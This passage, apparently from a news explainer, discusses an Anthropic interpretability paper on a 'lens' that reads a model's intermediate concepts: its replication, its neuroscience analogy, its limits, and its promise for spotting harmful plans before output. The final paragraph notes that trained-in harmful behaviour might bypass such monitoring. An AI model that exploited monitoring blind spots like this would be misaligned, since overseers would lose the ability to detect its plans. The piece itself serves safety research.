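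An outside reviewer with early access to the Anthropic paper and two colleagues reproduced several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence that the two are separate may be weaker for that model. The reviewer considered the lens useful for forming hypotheses about a model's thinking but less useful for confirming them, and wanted more data on how often the lens is wrong.

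The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to the rest of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts found by the lens play a similar functional role, but take no position on whether the models experience anything. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence for the functional comparison, but stress that Claude lacks a body and lasting memories of events, among other things. The case for using the lens as a measuring tool doesn't depend on this comparison.

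The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some readouts from later layers make no sense, and nobody knows whether they are errors or real content that people fail to recognise.

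These gaps matter most to anyone trying to catch a model planning something harmful. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could help, because such plans often appeared in it before the model's output. But they don't consider it sufficient. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass these concepts entirely, as continuing the Spanish passage did.
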